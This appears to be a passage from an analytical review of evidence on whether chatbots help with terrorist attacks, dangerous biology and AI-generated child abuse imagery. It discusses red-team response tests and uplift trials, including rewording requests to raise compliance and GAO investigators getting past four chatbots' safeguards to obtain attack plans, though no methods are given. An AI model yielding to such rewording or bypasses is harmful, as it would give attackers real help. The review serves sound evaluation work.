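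Someone whose request is refused can also try again. Tech Against Terrorism asked each question once, in English, and covered only 26 of the 151 terrorist uses on its list. It found that rewording a request without changing the technical content could raise compliance from 17 to 42 per cent. Models refused around 80 per cent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about several other kinds of weapon. The organisation therefore calls its result a conservative floor. That is a reasonable description of what models will say, but uplift could still be zero even if every model answered every question.

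In October 2026, the organisation reported a second test with more than 130 models, and three in five failed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject across hundreds of requests. That is a sensible standard for a safeguard, since one answer may be enough to help an attacker. But a model that refused nearly everything could still fail, so the failure rate does not support the headline of McElroy (2026), *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks*.

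The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested ten chatbots with CNN and collected 720 responses. According to AI CERTS's *Chatbots and Dual-Use Threat Mitigation After Killer Apps Report*, the testers posed as 13-year-olds in Ireland and the United States and went through nine violent scenarios, including school shootings, bombings and assassinations. Eight of the ten chatbots provided actionable help, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026). Because the testers posed as children, the test is useful for finding out whether a chatbot responds to an obvious warning sign, but less useful for judging how well a child could use the advice.

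The United States Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, went furthest towards producing a complete plan. In spring 2026 its investigators used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan either a bombing or an attack on the electricity grid. All four chatbots' safeguards intervened, but the investigators got past them, and each chatbot produced a plan in less than 12 hours. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* says the agency checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. ABC News reports one of the experts was a bomb squad commander.

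| Test | Models or chatbots | Main result | What counts towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Against Terrorism, July 2026 | 27 | About a third of answers were usable | An answer that the testers judged usable |
| Tech Against Terrorism, October 2026 | More than 130 | Three in five models failed | One complete answer about a mass-casualty subject, or a low overall score |
| CCDH and CNN, late 2025 | 10 | Eight chatbots helped | Actionable help for a simulated teenager |
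| GAO, spring 2026 | 4 | All four produced feasible plans | One plan from each chatbot, after investigators got past its safeguards |

### Why a usable answer is not uplift

These are all response tests, even though Tech Against Terrorism uses the word "uplift". They end once someone has judged whether the answers would be useful to an attacker.

A response test has no baseline, because nobody in it tries to plan an attack without the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot gives usable answers to 32 out of 100 questions. The test result would be the same whether a search engine could have given usable answers to 30 of those 32 questions, in which case the chatbot adds two, or to none of them, in which case it adds 32.

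Nobody attempts the task with the chatbot either. "Usable" is a judgement about a text, and a frightened teenager might misunderstand a text that an expert finds clear, fail to get the materials, or lose his nerve. But someone might also combine several incomplete answers into something that works. We can't tell from the rating of a single answer which of these is more common.

Tech Against Terrorism says that the usable answers went "beyond what is easily found by web search". That is the right comparison, but the organisation doesn't explain in its announcement how the comparison was made. To check the claim convincingly, researchers would give the same questions to people with a search engine and a fixed amount of time, then have experts grade both sets of answers without knowing which was which.

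GAO also makes a claim about uplift, writing that the information "wasn't new" but that the chatbots assembled it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The hours come from the test, but GAO describes no group that did the same job without AI, so the weeks or months seem to be an estimate. GAO also tried each chatbot only once. According to ABC News, investigators assigned the chatbots to the scenarios at random, but a randomised trial of uplift would assign people to work with or without a chatbot. A second team of investigators with only a search engine would have made the test far more informative.

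The comparison by Gupta and colleagues comes closest to a proper experiment, but it concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The public evidence on shootings, stabbings and ordinary bombings consists of cases, testimony and response tests, with no comparable control group.

Chatbots' help with planning violent attacks is harder to test in an experiment than their help with hacking. Volunteers in a hacking trial can break into a simulated network without hurting anyone, but a realistic plan for a massacre is dangerous as soon as it exists, because someone could carry it out. The experiment would also teach some volunteers how to kill people, and the more the chatbot helped, the more dangerous that would be. Researchers could screen volunteers for violent intentions, but then they would be testing people unlike the ones they worry about. They would also have to withhold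 much of the method and results, so outsiders could not easily check the work.

As a safer substitute, volunteers could organise a harmless event that requires similar research, logistics and timing, with and without a chatbot. This would measure how much a chatbot helps with planning in general, but not what it does for someone who is angry, isolated and afraid of getting caught.

### A coach or a manual?

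Without such experiments, the disagreement is mostly about what the attacker would otherwise have done. Sceptics argue that he would have found the same material anyway. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that would-be terrorists can fairly easily find instructions for weapons online without AI. OpenAI made essentially the same argument in the Las Vegas case. Dass doubts that AI will make attacks more successful or much more frequent, but he expects more attacks to involve AI in some way.

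Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, accepts that a determined person will eventually find most information. But he argues that chatbots change the speed, ease and completeness of the search, and that a manual is very different from "a bomb-making coach". A reader can't ask a manual to clarify a step or suggest what to do when something goes wrong. In the Boko Haram interviews, former members described asking for help whenever they did not understand something, which supports Hadley's point.

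But before chatbots, some attackers had human coaches. Dass described "virtual planners", people in conflict zones who used social media to encourage would-be attackers elsewhere, and said that lone attackers have to some extent moved to AI for this support. A chatbot may add little for someone who would have found a virtual planner, but it could add a lot for someone who knew no such person or was too nervous to contact one. Measuring a chatbot's effect therefore requires comparing it with a human planner for the first group and with a search engine for the second.

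Both sides also tend to focus on information, but a lack of information is often not what stops an attack. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that knowing how to build a weapon has rarely been the only limit on terrorists. They also need materials and organisation, and they have to want that kind of attack. Groups that depend on local people for recruits and money have reason to avoid indiscriminate killing. This argument is about catastrophic weapons and applies less well to stabbings and shootings, but a chatbot can teach less to people planning those attacks because they require little technical knowledge.

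A chatbot might still affect whether someone attacks at all. Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, told DW that there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is causing more people to become terrorists. She worries that a chatbot can validate a person's grievances and encourage them towards something they already half believe. In that case it doesn't matter that the instructions were already online, because the person might never have looked for them. None of the response tests measures whether chatbots lead to attempts that nobody would otherwise have made.

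Speed could matter in a similar way. A committed organisation can spend weeks on research, so saving that time may change little. During those weeks, an impulsive teenager might lose interest, or a parent or teacher might notice. If GAO's rough estimate of the time saved is close to right, the biggest effect may be on people who would otherwise have given up. Hadley says a large proportion of the people being radicalised in Europe and the United States are teenagers or children.

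Using a chatbot also carries a risk for the attacker that using a downloaded manual does not, because the company may keep a record of the conversation and its staff may report it. According to DW, the Canadian province of British Columbia plans to sue OpenAI for failing to report violent ChatGPT activity by an 18-year-old who later carried out a mass school shooting in February 2026. If companies reported such conversations, some attacks could be easier to stop, and chatbots could even reduce the number of successful attacks overall. Companies can't report conversations with an open-weight model that the attacker runs on his own computer.

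In March 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a letter that AI could "fundamentally alter the global terrorism landscape". Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to lower the barriers to planning and other activities, but not to transform terrorism overnight. The evidence so far fits Subrahmanian's view better. Europol was probably right that chatbots would help some attackers learn faster. It also suggested, more broadly, that a person with no knowledge could now get into terrorism more easily. That is plausible, especially for isolated teenagers, but the evidence for it is a handful of cases in which nobody knows what the attacker would have done without a chatbot.

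## Do chatbots help people with dangerous biology, on paper and in the laboratory?

Chatbots now help people a great deal with biology on paper. Researchers have not yet found a clear benefit in the laboratory, but the best trial used models from mid-2025, and so few people finished the work that a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected.

A deliberate epidemic could kill millions of people. Europol left dangerous biology out of the public version of its 2023 report, but in 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security warned that AI could lower the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The White House also discussed the risk from AI and biology in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

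Researchers have measured uplift more thoroughly in biology than in fraud, hacking or violent attacks, partly because volunteers can practise the relevant skills without making anything dangerous. Many laboratory techniques are the same for a dangerous virus and a harmless one.

### Written plans

Early trials found little benefit from chatbots. RAND's exercise had 15 teams and used models available in summer 2023. Teams with one model wrote slightly worse plans than teams with only the internet, and teams with another wrote slightly better ones, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The teams used the public versions of the models and were hindered by refusals.

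OpenAI published a larger trial in January 2024. Fifty biology experts and 50 students answered questions about planning a biological attack, some with GPT-4 and some with only the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the differences were 0.82 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant.

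*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, says the early controlled studies gave limited evidence that general-purpose models added much to what people could already do with the internet. That summary is fair for the models of 2023 but would not be for later ones.

Anthropic has repeatedly tested how well people plan with and without its models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, describe novices' gains in Anthropic's early 2025 trials as notable, and write that these gains contributed to the stricter safety level Anthropic chose for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic later tested biologists with doctorates, who did 1.97 times as well on a virology planning task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone, according to the model's system card.

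In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists earned 64 per cent of the available marks with a model and 37 per cent without, a statistically significant difference. The ratio of about 1.7 is lower than for Opus 4.5, but this doesn't mean that the newer model helped less, because the tasks were different and a group that scores 37 per cent without a model can improve by a factor of at most 2.7.

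Anthropic was testing its own products, and evidence of uplift obliges it to pay for stronger safeguards, so its finding of uplift is easier to believe than a finding of no uplift would have been. But the results are scores for written plans, and a plan can earn most of the marks and still contain one mistake that would make it fail. Graders did not consider even the best plans in the 2026 trial fully workable.

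Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, did not confirm that using a model materially improved participants' plans in biology. They required an improvement to be both statistically significant and large enough to matter. Participants had taken at least one college-level biology course but had no degree in the subject. Some used the model from the start, while others wrote a plan without it and then used it to revise. The researchers specified the weapon, the target and a fictional attacker's life story, so the trial could not show whether a model helps people choose what to attempt.

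It is hard to say why Anthropic and Amazon got different results, because they tested different models on different people and marked the plans differently. Amazon's participants knew much less biology than Anthropic's later ones, and may have been less able to tell good advice from bad.

A more recent planning trial has a weaker design because every participant used an AI model. Reflection, an AI company, gave novices five hours to write a plan with either an early version of its Beam model or Kimi K3, a rival from the Chinese company Moonshot. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but if both models had doubled people's scores, the two groups would still have scored the same. The trial was also small, and Reflection acknowledges that it included a significant outlier. It is reasonable evidence that Beam was not dramatically more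 helpful than Kimi K3, but very little evidence about how either model compares with a search engine.

### Problems with an answer key

Grading an attack plan takes judgement, and specialists can disagree. Zhang and colleagues, most of them from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, mainly used problems with fixed answers instead. On eight sets of difficult biology tasks, they compared novices who had several leading models with novices who had only the internet.

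Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program. Most of this second group did one longer task each, either with or without models. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours, far more than a typical chatbot test.

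Novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without models to over 17 per cent with them. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the figure. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, so it doesn't mean that the success rate was 4.16 times as high.

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 5 per cent means odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a success rate of about 18 per cent, roughly three and a half times the original rate. Converted the same way, the interval runs from about 2.4 to 5.3 times the original rate. The effect is still large and very unlikely to be due to chance.

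On a test of practical virology, novices averaged 5 per cent without models and 28 per cent with them. Experts who had only the internet averaged 22 per cent. The novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests where the two groups were compared. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and the novices may well have had longer, so the results do not show that novices with chatbots are better virologists than experts.

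Models didn't help on one set of tasks. Participants without models scored 58 per cent and those with models scored 53 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper in advance, and they suspect that this removed most of the advantage. If they are right, models help largely by finding the relevant science, and would help less if someone already had it. The result is shaky, though, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

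The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 per cent alone, while novices with models scored 25 per cent. On another test, the scores were 61 and 42 per cent. About 83 per cent of the novices with models tried to check the answers, and those who deferred to the models more tended to do better.

On a set of especially hard short questions, novices with models did better than the best model alone, getting 28 per cent right compared with 21 per cent. But where the model does better alone, people could gain a lot by learning when to trust it, even if nobody built a better model.

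### At the bench

A novice who answers a virology question correctly may still be unable to keep cells alive in a dish. Testing people's laboratory skills is slow and expensive, and the early attempts were small or short.

In the Los Alamos pilot, three of the five participants with a model succeeded on the first attempt, as did one of the five without. The later results are harder to interpret. Romero-Severson and colleagues let the others try again and report final totals of four out of five with the model and three out of five without, but they describe only one further success in the control group, which would make its total two. They also helped anyone who got stuck, so neither total shows what people could do without that help.

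The pilot is more useful for its observations. While designing the pilot, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could use sound and video. It often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A later version didn't do this, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on a different scale. Most of the team worked at Active Site, a research non-profit. The team recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

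Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but almost no instructions. They had to work out which methods, materials and machines to use, and could not ask another person for technical help. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. All five tasks used low-risk material. Three formed the core of the trial because together they represent the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. These were keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a virus that cannot reproduce by itself.

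The main outcome was success at all three. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The p-value was high (0.759) because Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test for whether models helped, and the small difference went the other way.

This result depends on nine people, and the model group would have been ahead if two more people with models had finished. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut the success rate by about three quarters, or they might have more than doubled it.

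The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent of participants would succeed without models and 40 per cent with them. The forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also expected much more success than there was. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

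More people succeeded at the individual tasks:

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With models (77 people) | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring out tiny volumes of liquid | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 |
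| Measuring the amount of RNA in a sample | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 |

The group with models did better at four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture (keeping cells alive) came closest to significance, with a one-sided p-value of 0.059, or roughly 0.1 on a two-sided test. People with models also succeeded at it about six days sooner on average.

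The cell culture result does reach significance when the comparison covers only the 128 people who attended nearly every session. Among them, 80 per cent of those with models succeeded, compared with 63 per cent of those without. Leaving out people who gave up can distort a trial, because access to a model might affect who gives up. There is no obvious sign of that here, since the comparison leaves out 13 people from the model group and 12 from the other. But Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so one of them could have reached significance by chance.

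In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to chatbots multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95 per cent credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which means there is a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies in that range, if the assumptions of the analysis are right. The same analysis puts the chance that models helped at all at about 85 per cent. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, though there may be none, and a fourfold benefit looks very unlikely.

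Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that more people with models than without completed 21 of them. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who completes the fourth step of a task has already completed the first three, so an early lead carries over into the later steps. The pattern still suggests that models helped people get started, much as they did in RAND's hacking trial.

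Small gains on each task do not necessarily multiply into a large gain overall. Active Site describes the chance of finishing all three core tasks as the product of the chances of finishing each. For people without models, that product is only about 1 per cent, but nearly 7 per cent of them finished all three, evidently because the same few people were good at all three tasks.

In cell culture, aptitude mattered about as much as access to models. Having models was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of success, and scoring one standard deviation higher on a test of reasoning with patterns was associated with about 1.9 times the odds. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average person and someone who beats five people in six. Using the models more did not predict success. A group looking for someone to do laboratory work might therefore gain as much by choosing a cleverer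 recruit as by giving an average one a chatbot.

### Why did the advantage shrink?

Models made novices about 3.5 times as successful on paper and about 1.4 times as successful in the laboratory. The uncertainty intervals for these two estimates barely overlap. Both groups of researchers used much the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so newer models can't explain the difference.

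The usual explanation is that laboratory work takes hands-on skills that are hard to convey in text. Biologists learn many things, such as how to keep a sample free of contamination or recognise unhealthy cells, by doing them or watching someone else. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

Over the eight weeks, people with access to the models became less convinced that the models helped, while people without access became more convinced that they would have.

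But hands-on skill can't be the whole explanation, because it predicts almost the opposite pattern of successes. Cell culture depends heavily on touch and eyesight, yet more than half the novices managed it with only the internet, and models seemed to help. Assembling DNA begins with choosing the right pieces from a list, which people can do entirely on a computer, but it was the only task at which the group with models did worse.

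Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out what had gone wrong. According to the original count, 56 people with access to models had requested the correct pieces of DNA but only 12 of them completed the task, which made manual work look like the obstacle.

However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces, some right and some wrong. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination, though the original count had already marked four of them as wrong. Another four had the right pieces but used the wrong method. That leaves 29 people who could have succeeded at the manual stage. Twelve of them did, which is a rate of 41 per cent rather than 21.

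By this count, 31 people made wrong choices that ruled out success whatever their manual skill, and 17 chose correctly but still failed. Some of the 31 would no doubt have failed at the bench even with the right choices. But the models often gave wrong advice, which a novice has little chance of noticing. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models were right only about 45 per cent of the time even when they said they were completely certain.

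Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. This matters more than the recount, because if bad advice was an important obstacle, a new trial could find a much larger effect even with equally skilled participants. Better models would help little if the main obstacle were poor manual skill.

Poor questions may have contributed. Four in ten people with access to models never uploaded a picture, although the models could process photographs of their cells or of an unfamiliar machine. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from mid-2025 handled badly worded requests much worse than those from 2026. But people who uploaded more pictures were no more successful at cell culture, so it isn't clear that teaching people to use chatbots would have helped much.

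Refusals explain very little of the gap. In the laboratory trial, the companies had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biology. In the study on paper, Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 per cent of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. This does not justify their conclusion that current safeguards hardly hinder misuse. The figure comes from software that sorted participants' written comments, and some participants may have had difficulties they did not mention. Participants were also answering test questions, which models may be less likely to refuse than requests for help with an attack. Refusals might still hinder a real offender, who cannot ask a company to turn off its filters.

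Laboratory robots could make hands-on skill less important. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks that combine biology with programming, and the leading models matched or exceeded human experts. One agent also wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which then assembled DNA successfully. The scores leave out questions that a model refused, so they measure what the models can do rather than what a customer would get. Someone still has to own the robot, stock it and notice when it goes wrong, but its user doesn't need manual skill for the steps it performs.

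Companies are also trying to make tests on paper more like laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which an agent must interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI points out that tests built from charts in scientific papers may leave out the ambiguous images and conflicting results of ordinary experiments. The new tasks should predict laboratory performance better than an exam does, although they still involve no human participants.

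### Novices or trained people?

Most of these trials test whether a complete beginner could become dangerous. Some critics think beginners are the wrong people to study. A biology graduate may lack only one or two skills, and a chatbot could supply those while still being far too weak to get a beginner through all the steps. Trained people can also ask better questions and notice wrong answers. If these critics are right, models will make trained people more dangerous first, and trials on beginners will detect the danger late.

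Two historical cases offer some support for this view. The FBI concluded that a scientist in the US Army's biodefence programme had carried out the deadly letter attacks of 2001. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo underground in 1995, had members with graduate degrees working on biological weapons. But the cult's biological weapons failed despite its money and trained staff, so education alone is not enough.

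The best reply is that novices far outnumber trained biologists. If one person in a million would start an epidemic given the ability, a country with 100 million adults would contain 100 such people, but its 100,000 trained biologists would include 0.1 on average. The biologists would be the greater danger only if each was more than 1,000 times as likely to succeed as a novice.

The number of novices hardly matters if each has practically no chance of success. It becomes important once models raise that chance to a level that is small but real. Trials with novices are the way to find out when that happens, so they can show when the number of potential attackers is about to become much larger. Trials with trained people can give an earlier warning.

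Almost all the evidence on trained people comes from written plans, which don't show whether chatbots help them in the laboratory. In OpenAI's early trial, the experts gained more from GPT-4 than the students did, but OpenAI had given the experts a special version that did not refuse requests. Anthropic's more recent trials found substantial gains among biologists with doctorates.

Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory. This suggests that inexperience is not the only reason AI helps less in the laboratory than on paper. But working scientists can already do most of their own experiments, so they have less to gain than a trained person attempting something new.

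A laboratory trial with trained people would be harder to run than one with novices. Novices all know fairly little, but one expert may have three years' experience and another 20, and chance could easily put more of the veterans in one group. To avoid this, each expert could do one task with a model and another without, and the researchers could compare the results. Half the experts would start with the model, so that practice did not favour either condition. The researchers would first have to find two equally difficult tasks.

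Luca Righetti, a senior author on the laboratory trial, describes other problems in a 2026 article for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define for new work than for work that follows an established method. Research with dangerous applications also needs closer supervision. He still wants researchers to start piloting such trials now, because the methods will take time to get right.

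Large trials cost less than one might expect, but they are slow. The trial with 153 people cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one well-known set of biology test questions. But it took four people more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. Righetti suggests a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests on paper for each new model in between.

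### What nobody has tested

The trial's success rates of 5 to 7 per cent almost certainly overstate a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus in the same amount of time. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory, the equipment and a stock of materials, and they made some of the tasks easier than the real work would be. Participants also did the stages separately and never had to carry the product of one into the next.

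A determined group, however, would not have to stop after 156 hours. Its members could ask strangers for advice on a forum, hire someone, or pay for training under a false pretext. Hong and colleagues ruled out outside help to isolate the effect of the models, so they could not test whether a model is more useful to someone who also has people to ask. A model might help a novice understand an expert's advice, or it might be redundant.

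The trial also did not include an open-weight model altered specifically for biology. Such a model might be weaker overall than the ones tested but better at an attacker's particular task. Its usefulness would depend on the attacker's data, computing power and skill, so researchers would have to decide what kind of attacker to imitate before measuring it.

The most obvious gap is the lack of a large laboratory trial with the models of 2026. Active Site intends to repeat its work, and Reflection writes in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. METR points out that the next trial will have a measured baseline for what novices can do without AI, which specialists disagreed about widely before 2025. If a future group with models succeeded 15 percentage points more often, the baseline would make it much clearer how far that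 was from what novices could do before.

Actual crimes can't yet show whether chatbots help people with dangerous biology. The former members of Boko Haram did not describe using chatbots for biological weapons. Even a complete absence of attacks would be only weak evidence that chatbots don't help attackers, because biological attacks were already very rare before chatbots. If serious attacks happened once every ten years on average, the chance of seeing none in the four years since ChatGPT's release would be about 67 per cent. If chatbots had doubled that rate, the chance would still be about 45 per cent.

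## What became of the warnings about child abuse imagery and propaganda?

Europol's 2023 report emphasized propaganda more than synthetic images and recordings. The harm documented since then suggests that the images and recordings deserved more emphasis. Investigators can identify victims of AI-generated child abuse imagery, but nobody has shown that chatbot propaganda changed many people's views outside an experiment.

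Europol mentioned child sexual abuse in 2023, but mostly in connection with text. A note by the Council of the EU (2023) summarises the concern as "notably the online grooming of children", in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. Europol focused on text because it had tested ChatGPT, which could then produce only text. But image generators, which create pictures from a description or alter existing ones, were already public. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse imagery and gets it removed, first saw AI-generated material in spring 2023, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026).

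### What the IWF found

The IWF's main count covers AI images and videos that its analysts have seen and judged realistic. UK law treats an AI image as a photograph if people can't tell the two apart. Cartoons and other unrealistic images are also illegal, but the IWF counts them separately.

| Period | Realistic AI images | Realistic AI videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,562, from one forum in one month | No comparable figure |
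| 2024 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | Not included in the count |

The 2023 figure comes from the IWF's first study of AI imagery, which sampled a single dark web forum. In one month, that forum produced more than half as many images as the IWF recorded in all of 2025. The yearly counts are therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate of how much material exists.

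The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the total for 2025 was 14 per cent higher than for 2024. All of this growth came from videos, as the number of still images fell by about a third. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* suggests that offenders may have switched to video when more open-source video models became available. It also says that the video count depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. The 260-fold rise in videos is therefore a poor measure of how fast the whole problem grew, though it is a good sign that realistic video became much easier to make.

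*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) compares the 6,310 images from the first half of 2026 with 4,512 in all of 2025, a total slightly lower than the one in the IWF's annual report. Because the 2026 period is half as long, the monthly rate rose almost threefold. But 2025 was a low year for still images, and the monthly rate in the first half of 2026 was about 80 per cent higher than in 2024.

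AI-generated material still made up only about 1 per cent of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. AI-generated videos tend to be more extreme than other criminal videos, with 65 per cent in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 per cent of the others.

This small share is hard to reconcile with Europol's statement that AI tools have "multiplied" the volume of abuse material online. If AI had even doubled the total, about half of all the material would be synthetic. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) reports that the IWF's confirmed reports of all kinds rose 7 per cent, from 291,730 to 312,030. But the IWF could be missing a lot, since Europol says that offenders often use models on their own computers and that bots make synthetic material inside encrypted chat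 groups. Europol may be right about a hidden increase, but it gave no figure.

Europol's casework is more convincing on how organised the offenders are. The Danish-led investigation of a subscription service found a community of around 1,500 members and customers in 29 countries, and led to 25 arrests. Paying customers in so many countries suggest steady demand for synthetic material.

### What 1.5 million American reports contained

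American technology companies must report suspected child abuse material to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 AI-related reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. NCMEC has no full-year count for 2026 yet.

These figures seem to show a 22-fold increase in one year, but most of the 2025 reports did not concern AI-generated images:

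| What the 2025 reports described | Reports |
|---|---|
| Possible abuse material that Amazon found in AI training data | 1.1 million |
| Users applying AI to an abuse file, with no written request included | 145,000 |
| A connection with AI, but too little information to tell what it was | 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate material from a file and a written request | 30,000 |
| Abuse material that companies said came from training data | 12,000 |
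| Users generating or possessing AI material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |

Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* showed how badly the reporting form had misled people. The form had only one box for "Generative AI", and companies ticked it for very different reasons. NCMEC announced 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of 2025, and newspapers and politicians treated them as a flood of synthetic imagery. But 380,000 came from Amazon, which said that none of them involved AI-generated material. Amazon had scanned its AI training data and reported files that seemed to match known abuse images. It had set its scanner to catch as much as possible, so many of the files may not have been abuse material at all.

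Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated material. That was reasonable on the evidence then, but it now looks too strong. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* later counted more than 182,000 reports of people possessing, generating or trying to generate such material, almost three times the total number of AI-related reports in 2024. The exact increase is unknown, because most of the 182,000 reports involve AI applied to an existing file, which may not always have produced a new image, and because companies may have become better at reporting.

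NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos between 2023 and 2025. Companies had labelled only about 11,000 files as AI-generated, although the reporting form had allowed them to since October 2023. Even the higher number is very small compared with the 61.8 million files that companies submitted in 2025 alone, though staff had not examined every file.

The number of victims matters more than the number of files. NCMEC knows of more than 275 children whom offenders depicted in AI material, and many of the offenders knew the child. In Britain, children can ask for help removing sexual images of themselves. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* says 420 such requests in the first half of 2026 concerned images the children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images may have been made with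 ordinary editing software.

### The National Crime Agency's warning

In July 2026 the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious and organised crime in Britain, warned parents that offenders were turning children's publicly shared photographs into abuse imagery. *NCA Issues Warning to Parents As Shared Child Photos Exploited by AI* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a case in which criminals took pupils' pictures from a British school's website, used them to make more than 100 sexual images and tried to blackmail the school.

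The warning described something that was already happening, and the school case shows the danger was real. But the agency issued it jointly with the IWF and used the IWF's video count, so the warning does not independently confirm that count. The agency also said it had "increasingly seen" offenders use AI against children, but gave no number. British police arrest nearly 1,000 people a month over online child sexual abuse, but the agency has not said how many of those cases involve AI.

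### Why the imagery itself is the evidence

Nobody can ethically run an uplift study on this crime, because volunteers would have to make illegal images. Those images could harm real children, since offenders often use pictures of actual victims to train or guide the models. A harmless substitute, such as asking people to edit pictures of buildings, would only measure how much easier AI makes image editing in general. The British government plans to let authorised bodies run response tests, which would check whether models can produce abuse imagery.

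An uplift study is also less necessary here than for fraud or hacking. Making a sexual image of a child is already a crime, and the image can hurt the child as soon as it exists, whereas a phishing email does no damage until someone falls for it. Each confirmed image is therefore evidence that AI can produce this material, that someone has used it to do so, and that harm has resulted.

Nobody can tell from the imagery what its makers would have done without AI. Some would have edited photographs by hand, and others would have looked for existing material. The IWF also says that viewing AI imagery can make a person more likely to go on to abuse a child. If so, the harm extends well beyond the children in the pictures, but counting images can't test the claim.

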